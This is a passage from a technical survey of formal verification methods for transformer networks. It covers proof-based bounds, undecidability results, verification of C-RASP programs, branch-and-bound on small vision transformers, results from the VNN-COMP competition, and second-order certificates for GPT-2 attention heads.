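The averaging step corrects the same error that interval arithmetic makes with $x - x$. Suppose one part of the model contributes $-y$ and another contributes $y + z$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10 and $z$ is either −0.1 or 0.1. The true minimum of the sum is −0.1, but minimizing each part separately gives −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. The averaging step averages the second part over $z$, which gives $y$, and moves that $y$ into the first part before minimizing. The two $y$ terms then cancel, and the bound is −0.1. The step helps only if the second part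 depends mostly on $y$, which the researchers knew from studying the weights.

### The weights that the explanation leaves out

The explanation of a model is never complete. Besides the preference for larger numbers, the attention scores contain small terms that depend on position. Setting these terms to zero left the average accuracy practically unchanged, at 99.93%. But a proof about the original model still has to account for them, by assuming that they take the values that do the most harm.

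This assumption weakens the bound greatly when several such terms combine. The scores between all pairs of numbers form a 64-by-64 matrix, and a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", describes it almost completely. Its singular value, which measures the pattern's strength, is about 7,800, while the next pattern's is about 13. Computing the matrix takes several matrix multiplications, which a shorter proof can avoid by approximating each factor separately. The errors in the factors are small, but the proof has to assume that they reinforce one another as much as possible. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude too large, which makes the accuracy bound useless.

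If the leftover entries in four matrices were random numbers of equal size, positive or negative, most of their products would cancel. With a hidden size of 32, the worst case for one entry of the final matrix would be about 180 times its typical size. Gross and colleagues suspect that the way such errors cancel in a trained network often has no short explanation. They suggest estimating the typical case instead of the worst case, but the result would no longer be a proof.

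They also found that proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models whose score matrix was closer to a single pattern. The relationship was moderate, explaining 41% of the variation where it was clearest. This suggests that the tightness of a bound partly reflects how well the researchers' explanation fits the model.

The models in this study have no feed-forward layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analyses a feed-forward ReLU layer in models that do another small arithmetic task, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Earlier studies had explained the other parts of these models but not how this layer computes its output. The paper gives a formal proof of how it does so.

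### Inputs of any length

If a model's vocabulary is finite and its input length is limited, one could in principle answer any question about its output by trying every possible text. This is impossible when the length is unlimited. For example, a company might want to prove that its spam filter never accepts a message of any length containing certain keywords. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether a given encoder accepts any input at all, the most basic question of this kind.

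They prove that no algorithm can always answer this question for a certain class of encoders with hard attention, which divides all the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. For example, scores of 2, 5 and 5 give weights of 0, 1/2 and 1/2. In these encoders, the scores may pass through a small ReLU network, the position vectors contain the position number and a running total of position numbers, and the arithmetic is exact.

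The proof uses a tiling problem. Given a finite set of tiles and rules about which tiles may be neighbours, the problem is to decide whether some triangle with rows of one, two, three and more tiles obeys the rules, starting and ending with prescribed tiles. No algorithm can always decide this. Sälzer and colleagues write a triangle row by row as a single text, with one symbol per tile, and build a four-layer encoder that accepts exactly the texts that describe valid triangles.

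The first two layers compute each tile's row and column. If the rows are numbered from 0, the tile below a tile in row $r$ is $r + 1$ places later in the text, so an attention head can find it and the network can check the rule. An algorithm that could decide whether this encoder accepts at least one text would also solve the tiling problem.

The table gives the main results with their assumptions. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time.

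| Assumptions | Does the encoder accept any input? |
|---|---|
| Hard attention, exact arithmetic | Undecidable |
| Hard attention, number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| Length at most $n$, any encoder that runs in polynomial time | Decidable |
| Fixed number of bits, softmax or hard attention, repeating position vectors | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits, any position vectors | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

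When inputs are limited to $n$ tokens, the difficulty depends on how $n$ is written. For classes that include the hard-attention encoders above, the problem is NP-complete if $n$ is written as $n$ strokes and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary, where a limit of a million tokens takes only 20 digits.

With a fixed number of bits, the encoder can distinguish only finitely many values, so a very long accepted text must contain pieces that can be removed without changing the output. If the encoder accepts any text at all, it therefore accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the encoder, and an algorithm can stop searching at that length. Computers use a fixed number of bits, so the question is decidable for transformers in real use, but searching texts up to an exponential length is impractical.

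Sälzer and colleagues left open whether their undecidability results also hold for softmax. The current version of *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) cites a 2026 proof that verification is also undecidable for softmax attention if each computation uses a finite number of bits with no fixed limit. The paper considers a simpler type of attention, in which each position attends to exactly one other. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same inputs is possible but EXPSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with exponential memory.

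This does not rule out the verifiers in the earlier sections, because they take inputs of a fixed length and can return "unknown".

### Verifying programs instead of networks

Another approach is to describe what a transformer does as a short program and verify the program. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) introduced C-RASP, a language for such programs, and showed how to convert them into softmax transformers. Each line of a C-RASP program computes a truth value or a count at every position of the input. A line can count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, add or subtract counts, or compare them.

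For example, a program can check whether square brackets are balanced by counting the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It marks an error at each position where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and accepts the text if there are no errors and the two counts are equal at the end. The text "[ ] ] [" has two brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because of the error at the third position.

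*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. The verifier translates a program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, where each count becomes a running total updated as symbols arrive. Kind2, an existing tool for checking Lustre programs, then tries to prove a property for inputs of every length. For instance, it can prove that two programs accept the same inputs, or return an input on which they differ.

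The verifier can't settle every case. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one input. The proof encodes equations over the whole numbers as programs and relies on the long-known result that no algorithm can always decide whether such an equation has a solution. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that the same question about programs is decidable, and NP-complete, for a restricted version of C-RASP called C-RASP+.

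These programs give their answer after a single pass over the input. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that softmax transformers can carry out any computation if they write out intermediate steps before answering. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every such transformer, whether it ever gives a particular answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested their verifier on 18 simple languages, such as balanced brackets and texts in which one letter is in the majority. One task was to find a small program equivalent to a given one. A search procedure proposed candidates, Kind2 checked them, and each counterexample became a new example for the search. The method found such a program for 15 of the 18 languages within the 300-second limit. Successful runs took 4 to 27 rounds, with about two to four seconds of verification per round.

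An equivalence proof shows only that a program agrees with the reference program, which may itself be wrong. The paper's appendix describes the majority language as texts with at least as many $a$'s as $b$'s, but the program printed below that description accepts texts with at most as many $a$'s as $b$'s. This may just be a misprint, but Kind2 could not detect it because it has no access to the description.

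There is also no proof connecting these programs to trained transformers, so a result proved for a program doesn't apply to a trained network. Jiang and colleagues construct the programs from examples, not from a network's weights. The transformers they trained on the same languages often learned them only approximately. For texts of the form "ababab", the transformer's accuracy was 98.1% at the lengths used in training and 90.9% at 101 to 150 symbols, while the C-RASP program for this language is right at every length.

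The verifier does not yet cover robustness either. Jiang and colleagues leave it to future work, since it is unclear what should count as a small change to a text of arbitrary length. They suggest counting the symbols that differ, or the edits needed to turn one text into the other.

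## Branch and bound on two small vision transformers

The exact solver of Liao and colleagues does not work for softmax, because softmax gives every token some weight and so leaves no yes-or-no choice to record. A verifier can still split the problem into smaller ones with tighter bounds. The main tests of this approach use small vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token.

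### Branch and bound for ReLU networks

Branch and bound keeps a pool of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem. The verifier removes a subproblem and computes a lower bound on the score difference. If the bound is positive, that subproblem is finished. Otherwise, the verifier splits one of the ReLUs at zero and adds both halves to the pool. If the pool empties, the original property is proved. If time runs out first, the verifier returns "unknown".

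A split makes the ReLU linear and also excludes the inputs in the ball that give the ReLU's input $z$ the wrong sign. CROWN's last step does not use this restriction, because it minimizes over the whole ball. Suppose a subproblem requires $z = x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the score difference is at least $0.5 + x_1 + x_2$. Over the whole box, this bound can be as low as −1.5. But $z$ is never negative in this subproblem, so subtracting a non-negative multiple of it can only lower the bound, which is therefore still valid. Subtracting $z$ once leaves 0.5, which proves the subproblem safe. The verifier α,β-CROWN chooses these multiples and the slopes of the ReLU lines together by gradient ascent.

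### Splitting curves and products

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which extends α,β-CROWN to split any nonlinear operation.

A ReLU has one sensible splitting point, at zero. An exponential stays curved over any range, so a split reduces the error without removing it, and the verifier has to choose where to split. GenBaB searches for the split point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. For the exponential between −1 and 1, with the tangent at the middle of each range as the lower line, the area is 1.09 before the split, 0.29 after a split at 0, and 0.27 after a split at the best point, near 0.16. The best point is to the right of the middle because the exponential's slope increases faster there.

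GenBaB computes these points in advance for many ranges and stores them in a table. This takes about 12 minutes for a vision transformer, but the same table works for every image. If the table has no valid point for a range, GenBaB splits it in the middle.

GenBaB must also choose which number to split, and recomputing the whole bound for every candidate would take too long. It therefore recalculates only the lines for the operations that use the candidate directly, which gives a bound in terms of the candidate $t$. It then replaces $t$ with a linear function of the input that it stored during the first attempt at a proof. For example, if one side of a split gives a score difference of at least $2 - 3t$, and the stored bound is $t \le 0.2 + 0.5x$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, then $t$ is at most 0.7 and the estimated lower bound is 2 − 2.1 = −0.1. An older rule for ReLU networks drops the term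 in $t$, which makes its estimates less accurate.

For products, GenBaB uses an adjustable mix of the two planes, the same family that BuFFeT and the verifier of Huang and colleagues optimize. Splitting one factor's range at its midpoint also halves the average gap these planes leave in each subproblem.

Splitting helps the softmax less directly, because GenBaB saves time by narrowing only the range of the number it splits and leaving all later ranges unchanged. In the earlier example of two tokens with scores between −1 and 1, the separate ranges of the exponential and the reciprocal allowed an impossible attention weight of 3.69. Splitting the first score at 0 gives better lines for its exponential, but the multiplication still uses the old ranges, so it still allows 3.69. Recomputing the ranges would lower this to 1.99 in the subproblem with the higher scores. To tighten the multiplication,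 GenBaB has to make a further split on one of the two factors.

### What splitting adds on vision transformers

Shi and colleagues trained four vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained the models on images that an attack had altered, because ordinary training leaves networks so fragile that proofs succeed only for much smaller perturbations. Each colour value could change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They removed the images that plain CROWN could verify as robust and those that an attack could make the model misclassify, kept at most 100 per model, and gave GenBaB 300 seconds per image. The table shows how many of the remaining images each method verified.

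| Model | Images | DeepT | α,β-CROWN without splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| Total | 300 | 2 | 22 | 235 | 242 |

Splitting raised the number of images verified from 22 to 242 out of 300, far more than improving any single relaxation would likely achieve on these models. Nearly all of the gain came from splitting the ReLUs in the feed-forward layers. Also splitting the products, exponentials and other nonlinear operations added only 7 images. One reason may be that the ranges were not updated after each split. Another may be that the feed-forward layers caused most of the looseness in these models.

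DeepT's total of 2 is weak evidence against zonotopes, because the filter removed every image that plain CROWN could prove, and DeepT might have proved many of those too.

The new selection rule did not help on these models either. When the verifier could split only ReLUs, it verified as many images on each model with an existing rule as with the new one. The new rule's benefit is clearest on networks that use sine functions instead of ReLUs. On one of these, α,β-CROWN verified 4 of 100 images without splitting and 9 with an older rule that always splits in the middle, while GenBaB verified 60.

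Another test used Wei and colleagues' three attention-based digit classifiers on 500 unfiltered MNIST images, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.02.

| Network | Softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Upper bound from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

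GenBaB verifies most of the cases where the attack finds no counterexample on the small and medium networks, but fewer than half on the large one. On the large network, the better softmax bounds also beat α,β-CROWN when neither uses splitting. These bounds can be combined with splitting, because GenBaB can split a problem regardless of which relaxation the verifier uses to bound the pieces.

### The competition's vision transformer benchmark

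Researchers have compared verifiers since 2020 in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. The organizers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an answer of "unknown" earns none. α,β-CROWN won each year from 2023 to 2026.

Its developers also proposed the vision transformer benchmark, which grew out of their work on GenBaB. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two models as follows.

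| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size in pixels | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Largest change during training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The models have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and use batch normalization instead of layer normalization. The second model was also trained with a small penalty for loose interval bounds. Each model comes with 100 CIFAR-10 images, and a tool has 100 seconds to prove that no change of up to 1/255 in each colour value alters the prediction.

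The developers removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily prove robust and images that an attack could break within 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each. The share of the benchmark that a tool solves is therefore not the model's certified accuracy, which is the share of all test images for which the model is provably robust. Suppose a model classifies 600 of 1,000 test images correctly, the attack breaks 100 of these, and the CROWN-like method proves another 300 robust. A tool that proves 120 of the remaining 200 solves 60% of the benchmark, but the model's certified accuracy is 42%, because 420 of the 1,000 images have proofs.

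The table gives the 2026 results on this benchmark and each tool's errors across the competition's regular benchmarks. The error count includes claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid.

| Tool | Images proved, of 200 | Errors on all regular benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 94 |
| n2v | 20 | 0 |

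Because of the filter, the 123 images that α,β-CROWN proved robust are a fair measure of how much optimized bounds and splitting add to plain CROWN. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved no images on this benchmark. That agrees with the GenBaB experiments, though the tool may also have failed for technical reasons.

Other teams have largely caught up with α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck nearly matched it on this benchmark and placed second overall. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write it over two months. PyRAT gets useful results with zonotopes, so linear bounds are no longer the only method that works.

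ACT's perfect result needs independent confirmation. The tool came tenth overall and was weak on comparable tasks. On CIFAR-100 image classifiers, for example, it proved 35 cases while α,β-CROWN proved 127. It would be surprising if it had really proved robustness for 77 more vision transformer images than the competition's winner. A program that answered "proved" to every question would also have scored 200, because the competition penalizes a false proof only when someone has a valid counterexample, and the filter removed the images with known counterexamples.

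ACT may still be right. No tool found a counterexample for any of the 200 images, and ACT has a check that compares its bounds with sampled runs of the network, though such a check can't rule out errors. Without ACT's claim, 77 images have neither a proof from α,β-CROWN nor a known counterexample.

### Larger networks without attention

The competition also includes VGG16, a convolutional image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 1,800 times as many as the larger vision transformer. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

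The comparison shows that a network's parameter count does not determine how hard it is to verify. VGG16's convolutions are linear, so the verifier handles them exactly. Its nonlinear operations are ReLUs and max pooling, which picks the largest of several numbers. The properties checked on VGG16 may also be easier to verify. Some allow only a single pixel to change and others allow all 150,528 input values to change, while the vision transformer benchmark always allows all 3,072 values to change.

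Transformers can also be easier to verify when fewer inputs vary. Another benchmark has networks of up to 68 million parameters that contain image generators, some with a vision transformer. Only five input numbers vary, and the two best tools solved 20 of the 21 cases.

### Wrong answers and hidden counterexamples

A bug can make a verifier unsound even when its method has been proved sound. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report such a case on the vision transformer benchmark in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. The verifier Marabou used Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, to search for a counterexample. Gurobi could return a result that none existed when one should have, and Marabou would then treat that result as a proof. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the problem.

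Comparing proofs with attacks can also expose errors. Published Marabou results include claimed proofs for 96 of 100 images on a network with sigmoid activations. Shi and colleagues found that an attack succeeded on 8 of 100 images. If the networks and images are the same, at least four of the proofs must be false.

An attack can expose a false proof only if it finds a counterexample, so two competition benchmarks use cases designed to test the verifiers. One encodes 100 logic formulas as ReLU networks, much as *Reluplex* does in its hardness proof. The organizers know which half of the formulas have a solution, so they can check every answer. In 2026, four tools got all 100 right, while SuperSimple made 14 errors.

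The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. The table shows the 2026 results of four tools on its 60 cases.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

NeuralSAT made its other 86 errors on the competition's text benchmark. Even established verifiers return wrong answers, so a proof from a single tool deserves some caution.

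Neither test covers attention, because the networks in both contain only linear layers, convolutions and ReLUs. The tests would therefore miss a bug in the code for the softmax or for products of two varying numbers. The vision transformer benchmark contains these operations, but its developers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because they removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples. They refer instead to a 2024 study that tests soundness on models including vision transformers.

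### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Floating-point rounding is a problem even for a verifier without bugs. The common 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217, so it rounds 16,777,216 + 1 to 16,777,216. As a result, (16,777,216 + 1) - 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 - 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network but add its terms in a different order can therefore produce slightly different scores.

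Rounding can invalidate a certificate in two ways. The verifier may compute a lower bound of 0.000001 when the exact bound is slightly negative. Or the bound may be correct for exact arithmetic, but rounding in the running network may turn a narrow lead for the correct class into a tie or a loss. A proof with a large margin is much safer against both errors.

Verifiers can avoid the first problem by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. To avoid the second, they also have to allow for the network's own rounding errors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a claim by PyRAT's developers that the tool is floating-point sound. In 2026 the developers limited this claim to ordinary processors, but they entered the tool on a machine with a graphics card, so the guarantee may not apply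 to all 70 of its vision transformer proofs.

The competition faces the same problem when it checks counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs that exceeded the specification's limits by a small tolerance. If a property held within the stated ball but failed just outside it, one tool could prove the property, another could return a counterexample, and both could count as correct.

The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated limits. The organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program and check the output. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. It makes results reproducible, but a counterexample very close to the boundary may still be valid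 on one computer and invalid on another.

Checking a claimed proof is harder because there is no single input to run. The organizers eventually want to require tools to supply a proof that another program can check, as Katz and colleagues suggested in 2017.

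## Certifying single attention heads of GPT-2

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows how to distinguish a loose bound from a fragile model when certifying a single attention head. The single-author preprint proves a limit on how loose its bounds can be and tests them on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Ataei has published the code and the exact worst cases, but the proofs and experiments still need independent confirmation.

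### The problem for one head

Ataei keeps the head's weights fixed and lets each input token vector, taken after layer normalization, vary within its own convex set, such as a ball or a box. The head's output is also a vector, so the verifier measures it along one chosen direction, such as the difference between the vectors that GPT-2 uses to score two possible next tokens. In that case, the measurement is what the head adds directly to the difference between the two tokens' scores, as long as the scale of the final normalization stays the same.

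Let $a_j$ be the attention weight of token $j$ and $h_j$ its value along the chosen direction. The problem is to find the maximum of

$$\varphi = \sum_j a_j h_j$$

over all allowed inputs. A certificate here is an upper bound on this maximum. Reversing the direction gives a lower bound on the minimum.

### Where the difficulty comes from

The problem becomes hard when the query and a key vary together. With the softmax alone, where the values are fixed and each score varies in its own interval, a verifier can find the exact maximum by sorting, as Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi showed.

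Ataei proves that deciding whether the output can reach a given threshold is NP-hard when two tokens, one of them the query, each vary within a box. The proof encodes the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

Let $u$ contain the varying coordinates of the query and $v$ those of the other token, with every coordinate between −1 and 1. Let the score be a multiple of $u^\top Q v$. This expression is linear in each coordinate, so it reaches its maximum with every coordinate at −1 or 1. The signs in $v$ divide the graph's points into two groups.

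The matrix $Q$ comes from Alon and Naor's *Approximating the Cut-Norm via Grothendieck's Inequality*. It has two rows for each edge. One row has a 1 at the first endpoint and a −1 at the second, and the other row has the signs reversed. If the endpoints are in different groups, the rows give 2 and −2, which contribute 4 in total with the right signs in $u$. If they are in the same group, both rows give 0. The maximum of $u^\top Q v$ is therefore four times the maximum cut.

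The query token, as a key, has score 0 and value 0, and the other token has score $s$ and value 1, so the output is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which rises with $s$. Any division of a triangle's vertices into two groups cuts at most two of the three edges, so $u^\top Q v$ is at most 8. Ataei divides this by the sum of the absolute entries of $Q$, which is 12 here, so the largest output is 0.661. Cutting all three edges would give an output of 0.731. An algorithm that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach a given threshold could also solve maximum cut quickly.

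Even a close approximation is hard to compute. Ataei rescales the construction so that the score ranges over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. An upper bound within 1/200 of the output's range would determine the maximum cut to within about 4%. Håstad proved in 2001 that no polynomial-time algorithm can always come closer than about 6% unless P = NP. The argument also works for smaller score ranges, because in this construction the output's range shrinks along with the scores.

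Both hardness results rely on boxes, because the corners of a box represent the possible cuts. If balls centred at zero replace the boxes in the same construction, the worst case is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open the complexity for balls in general. The GPT-2 tests use balls, so these theorems do not explain any looseness found in those tests.

### Exact answers when the query is fixed

If the query does not vary, each score depends on only one token. The output is a ratio of two sums,

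$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

and it exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when $\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda)$ is positive. Each term in this sum involves one token, so the verifier can maximize the terms separately and add up the results. It then adjusts $\lambda$ until the total is zero, and that $\lambda$ is the exact maximum.

Suppose one key is fixed, with score 0 and value 0. Another key has a score $s$ between −1 and 1 and a value of $(1-s)/2$, so its value falls as its score rises. To test whether the output can reach $\lambda = 0.3$, the verifier adds −0.3 for the fixed key and at most 0.274 for the varying one, at $s = -0.6$. The total is negative, so the output never reaches 0.3. For $\lambda = 0.25$ the total is positive, so the output can exceed 0.25. Repeating the test with other values of $\lambda$ narrows the maximum to 0.284, at a score of about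 −0.57.

When a token in GPT-2 can be anywhere in a ball, its possible pairs of score and value form a filled ellipse. Each term is largest at one of at most five points on the edge of the ellipse, so the calculation is short. It took a median of 0.13 seconds per case.

A similar method solves the case where each token can be replaced by candidates from a list, even if the query token can also change. The verifier fixes each query candidate in turn and tries the candidates for every other token separately. With 20 tokens and 10 candidates for each, there are $10^{20}$ combinations, but the verifier computes only about 2,000 scores. The method applies directly to word substitutions only in the first layer, because the token vectors no longer vary independently in later layers.

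| What varies | Difficulty of finding the worst case |
|---|---|
| Scores in separate intervals, with fixed values | Exact, by sorting |
| Keys in boxes or balls, with a fixed query | Exact, in polynomial time |
| Any tokens, each with a list of candidates | Exact, in polynomial time |
| Query and key in boxes | NP-hard with two tokens |
| The same, with a score range of length 1.12 to 2 | No polynomial-time bound within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP |

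The number of tokens is fixed in all of these problems, so the undecidability results for inputs of any length do not apply.

### Why scores and values have to be bounded together

In the example with two keys, the varying key's attention weight is at most 0.731 and its value is at most 1. A verifier that treats these two ranges separately gets an upper bound of 0.731, while the true maximum is 0.284. The weight is largest at $s = 1$ and the value is largest at $s = -1$, so no input produces both.

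A better formula for these ranges would not help, because a second head can have the same score and value ranges and a true maximum of 0.731. In that head, the score and the value depend on different coordinates of the token, so both can be at their largest together. A bound computed from the ranges alone is the same for both heads, so it must be at least 0.731 to be valid for the second. Ataei uses this argument to show that the exact sorting method can still be loose when the values vary.

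Making the perturbation smaller does not solve the problem either. The next table shows the example with the score limited to the range from $-\rho$ to $\rho$.

| $\rho$ | True maximum | Bound from separate ranges | Gap | Range of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2613 | 0.2887 | 0.0275 | 0.0250 |
| 0.01 | 0.2512 | 0.2538 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

As the radius $\rho$ shrinks, the gap and the output's range both shrink, and the gap remains about as large as the range. Ataei calls such a certificate first-order because its gap is proportional to the radius. The gap of a second-order certificate is at most proportional to the square of the radius.

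The output of a trained head usually changes in proportion to the radius, so a gap that shrinks with the square of the radius becomes a negligible share of that change as the radius shrinks. The heads in the hardness proof are an exception because their scores contain only products of two deviations, so the output's range also shrinks with the square of the radius.

### The moment relaxation

Ataei's second-order certificate introduces a new variable for each product of two varying quantities, such as an attention weight and a token's deviation from its original vector. This makes the scores and the output linear in the variables. The verifier arranges the products in a square matrix and requires it to be positive semidefinite, so the implied square of any weighted sum of the original quantities is never negative. The products from a real input always meet this condition, but other matrices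 can too, so the result is an upper bound that may not be exact.

Such a matrix can be thought of as describing averages over many inputs instead of the products for a single input. The average of a product differs from the product of the averages by the covariance, which is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. For example, if an attention weight lies between 0.48 and 0.52, its standard deviation is at most 0.02. If the token's value moves by at most 0.05 in either direction, the error in their product is at most 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Halving the radius roughly halves both factors, which divides the error by about four. The same reasoning applies to the product of a query and a key.

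The softmax adds a third error. Let $t_j$ be the logarithm of an attention weight, so that $a_j = e^{t_j}$. The verifier can impose $a_j \ge e^{t_j}$ exactly, because the points above an exponential curve form a convex set. For the upper bound, it uses the straight line between the curve's end points over the range of $t_j$. This line is too high by at most about 0.13% of the largest possible weight if the range has width 0.1, and by at most about 0.03% if the width is 0.05.

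Ataei proves that the total gap is at most the sum of these three errors, which the verifier can compute before it solves the relaxation. The proof also shows that extra attention on a token raises the bound only if the token's value is above the output, so slack on a token with a low value has little effect on the bound.

The limit on each weight's variance is essential. On small synthetic heads, the gap grew as the radius to the power 2.00 to 2.02, as predicted for a second-order certificate. When Ataei replaced the limit with a weaker one, the exponent fell to between 1.10 and 1.35.

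Ataei constructs a two-key head whose gap shrinks no faster than the square of the radius, so the order cannot be improved for this relaxation. The constants in the proof do not depend explicitly on the number or dimension of the tokens, but they do depend on the lengths of the token vectors and on the weight matrices, so they can still be larger in larger models.

### Adding up separate worst cases

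CROWN and similar verifiers bound one operation at a time. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested how much such methods could gain on ReLU networks from the best possible convex relaxation of each layer. It used more than 22 years of processor time and found only slight improvements over an existing fast verifier. This barrier can be overcome with a tighter relaxation of each neuron, as in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), or with branch and bound.

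Ataei proves a related limit for the curved part of a function, which is what remains after subtracting its value and its linear part at the original input. Suppose that this part is $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$ and that $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ lies in a ball of radius $\rho$ around zero. The ball constrains the squares together, so the true maximum is $\rho^2$. But each coordinate can reach $\rho$ on its own, so a verifier that bounds the squares separately gets an upper bound of $3\rho^2$.

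Optimizing the slopes of the linear bounds cannot remove this error. A line that bounds $x^2$ from above on $[-\rho, \rho]$ must be at least $\rho^2$ at both ends, so it is also at least $\rho^2$ at the midpoint, whatever its slope. At the original input, all three coordinates are at their midpoints, so the three lines sum to at least $3\rho^2$. A moment relaxation gives the exact maximum in this example because it bounds the squares together. GPT-2's layer normalization computes a variance from 768 coordinates, and the same effect makes the linear bound on the variance's quadratic part 767 times too large.

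To see whether this happens in a trained network, Ataei applied CROWN to the curved parts of GPT-2 layers, including both attention and feed-forward, while perturbing one token at the layer's input. Over 132 cases, the sum of the separate maxima was a median of 140 times the true second-order maximum. At the two smaller of the three radii tested, CROWN's bound was 1.3 to 2.3 times that sum. These ratios don't apply to a layer's whole output, which also has a linear part that CROWN can bound much more accurately. The theorem likewise doesn't prove that CROWN must be loose on a single head's output.

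### Tests on the heads of GPT-2 small

Ataei tested each head on five plain English sentences of 19 to 22 tokens and measured the head's output along the direction of its original output. The perturbation set was a ball around each normalized token vector, with a radius between 0.1% and 2% of the vector's length in most tests. The main tests let every token vary, including the query, and covered 6,480 combinations of head, sentence, position and radius. A GPT-2 head uses only the current token and the ones before it, so the relaxation handled 5, 9 or 13 tokens at a time.

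The following table gives the median gap as a share of the output's range. The first-order certificate uses separate ranges for the attention weights and the values.

| Radius | First-order certificate | Second-order certificate | Cases with a second-order gap of at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.5% | 0.9% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 21.3% | 1.9% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 23.3% | 4.8% | 88% |
| 1% | 32.2% | 13.5% | 37% |
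| 2% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 24% |

The first three rows use 5 tokens, and the last two combine all three lengths. At the smallest radii, the results match the theory well. When the radius doubles, the first-order gap stays near 20% of the output's range, while the second-order gap's share of that range roughly doubles.

With a varying query, the exact worst case is unknown, so Ataei measured these gaps from the largest output that a search had found, and the true gaps could be smaller. With a fixed query, Ataei computed exact worst cases for 17,280 combinations, including all 144 heads. For 5 tokens, the median gap between the second-order certificate and the exact worst case was 0.4% of the output's range at a radius of 0.2%, and 4.8% at a radius of 2%. The search also found practically the exact worst case in each of these 5-token cases, which suggests that it may work well with a varying query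 too.

The certificates become loose at small radii because the attention weights are very sensitive. For the token with the widest range, the upper limit on the weight was typically about 14 times the lower limit at a radius of 1%, but only about 1.3 times at 0.1%.

Splitting the score ranges reduces the gap further. On one 5-token sentence, at a radius of 1%, solving up to 24 relaxations per head reduced the median gap from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range.

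### Comparison with CROWN and α-CROWN

Ataei ran CROWN and α-CROWN on 5,760 of the same cases, using the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues. The table gives median gaps for 5 tokens, again as shares of the output's range.

| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Second-order certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
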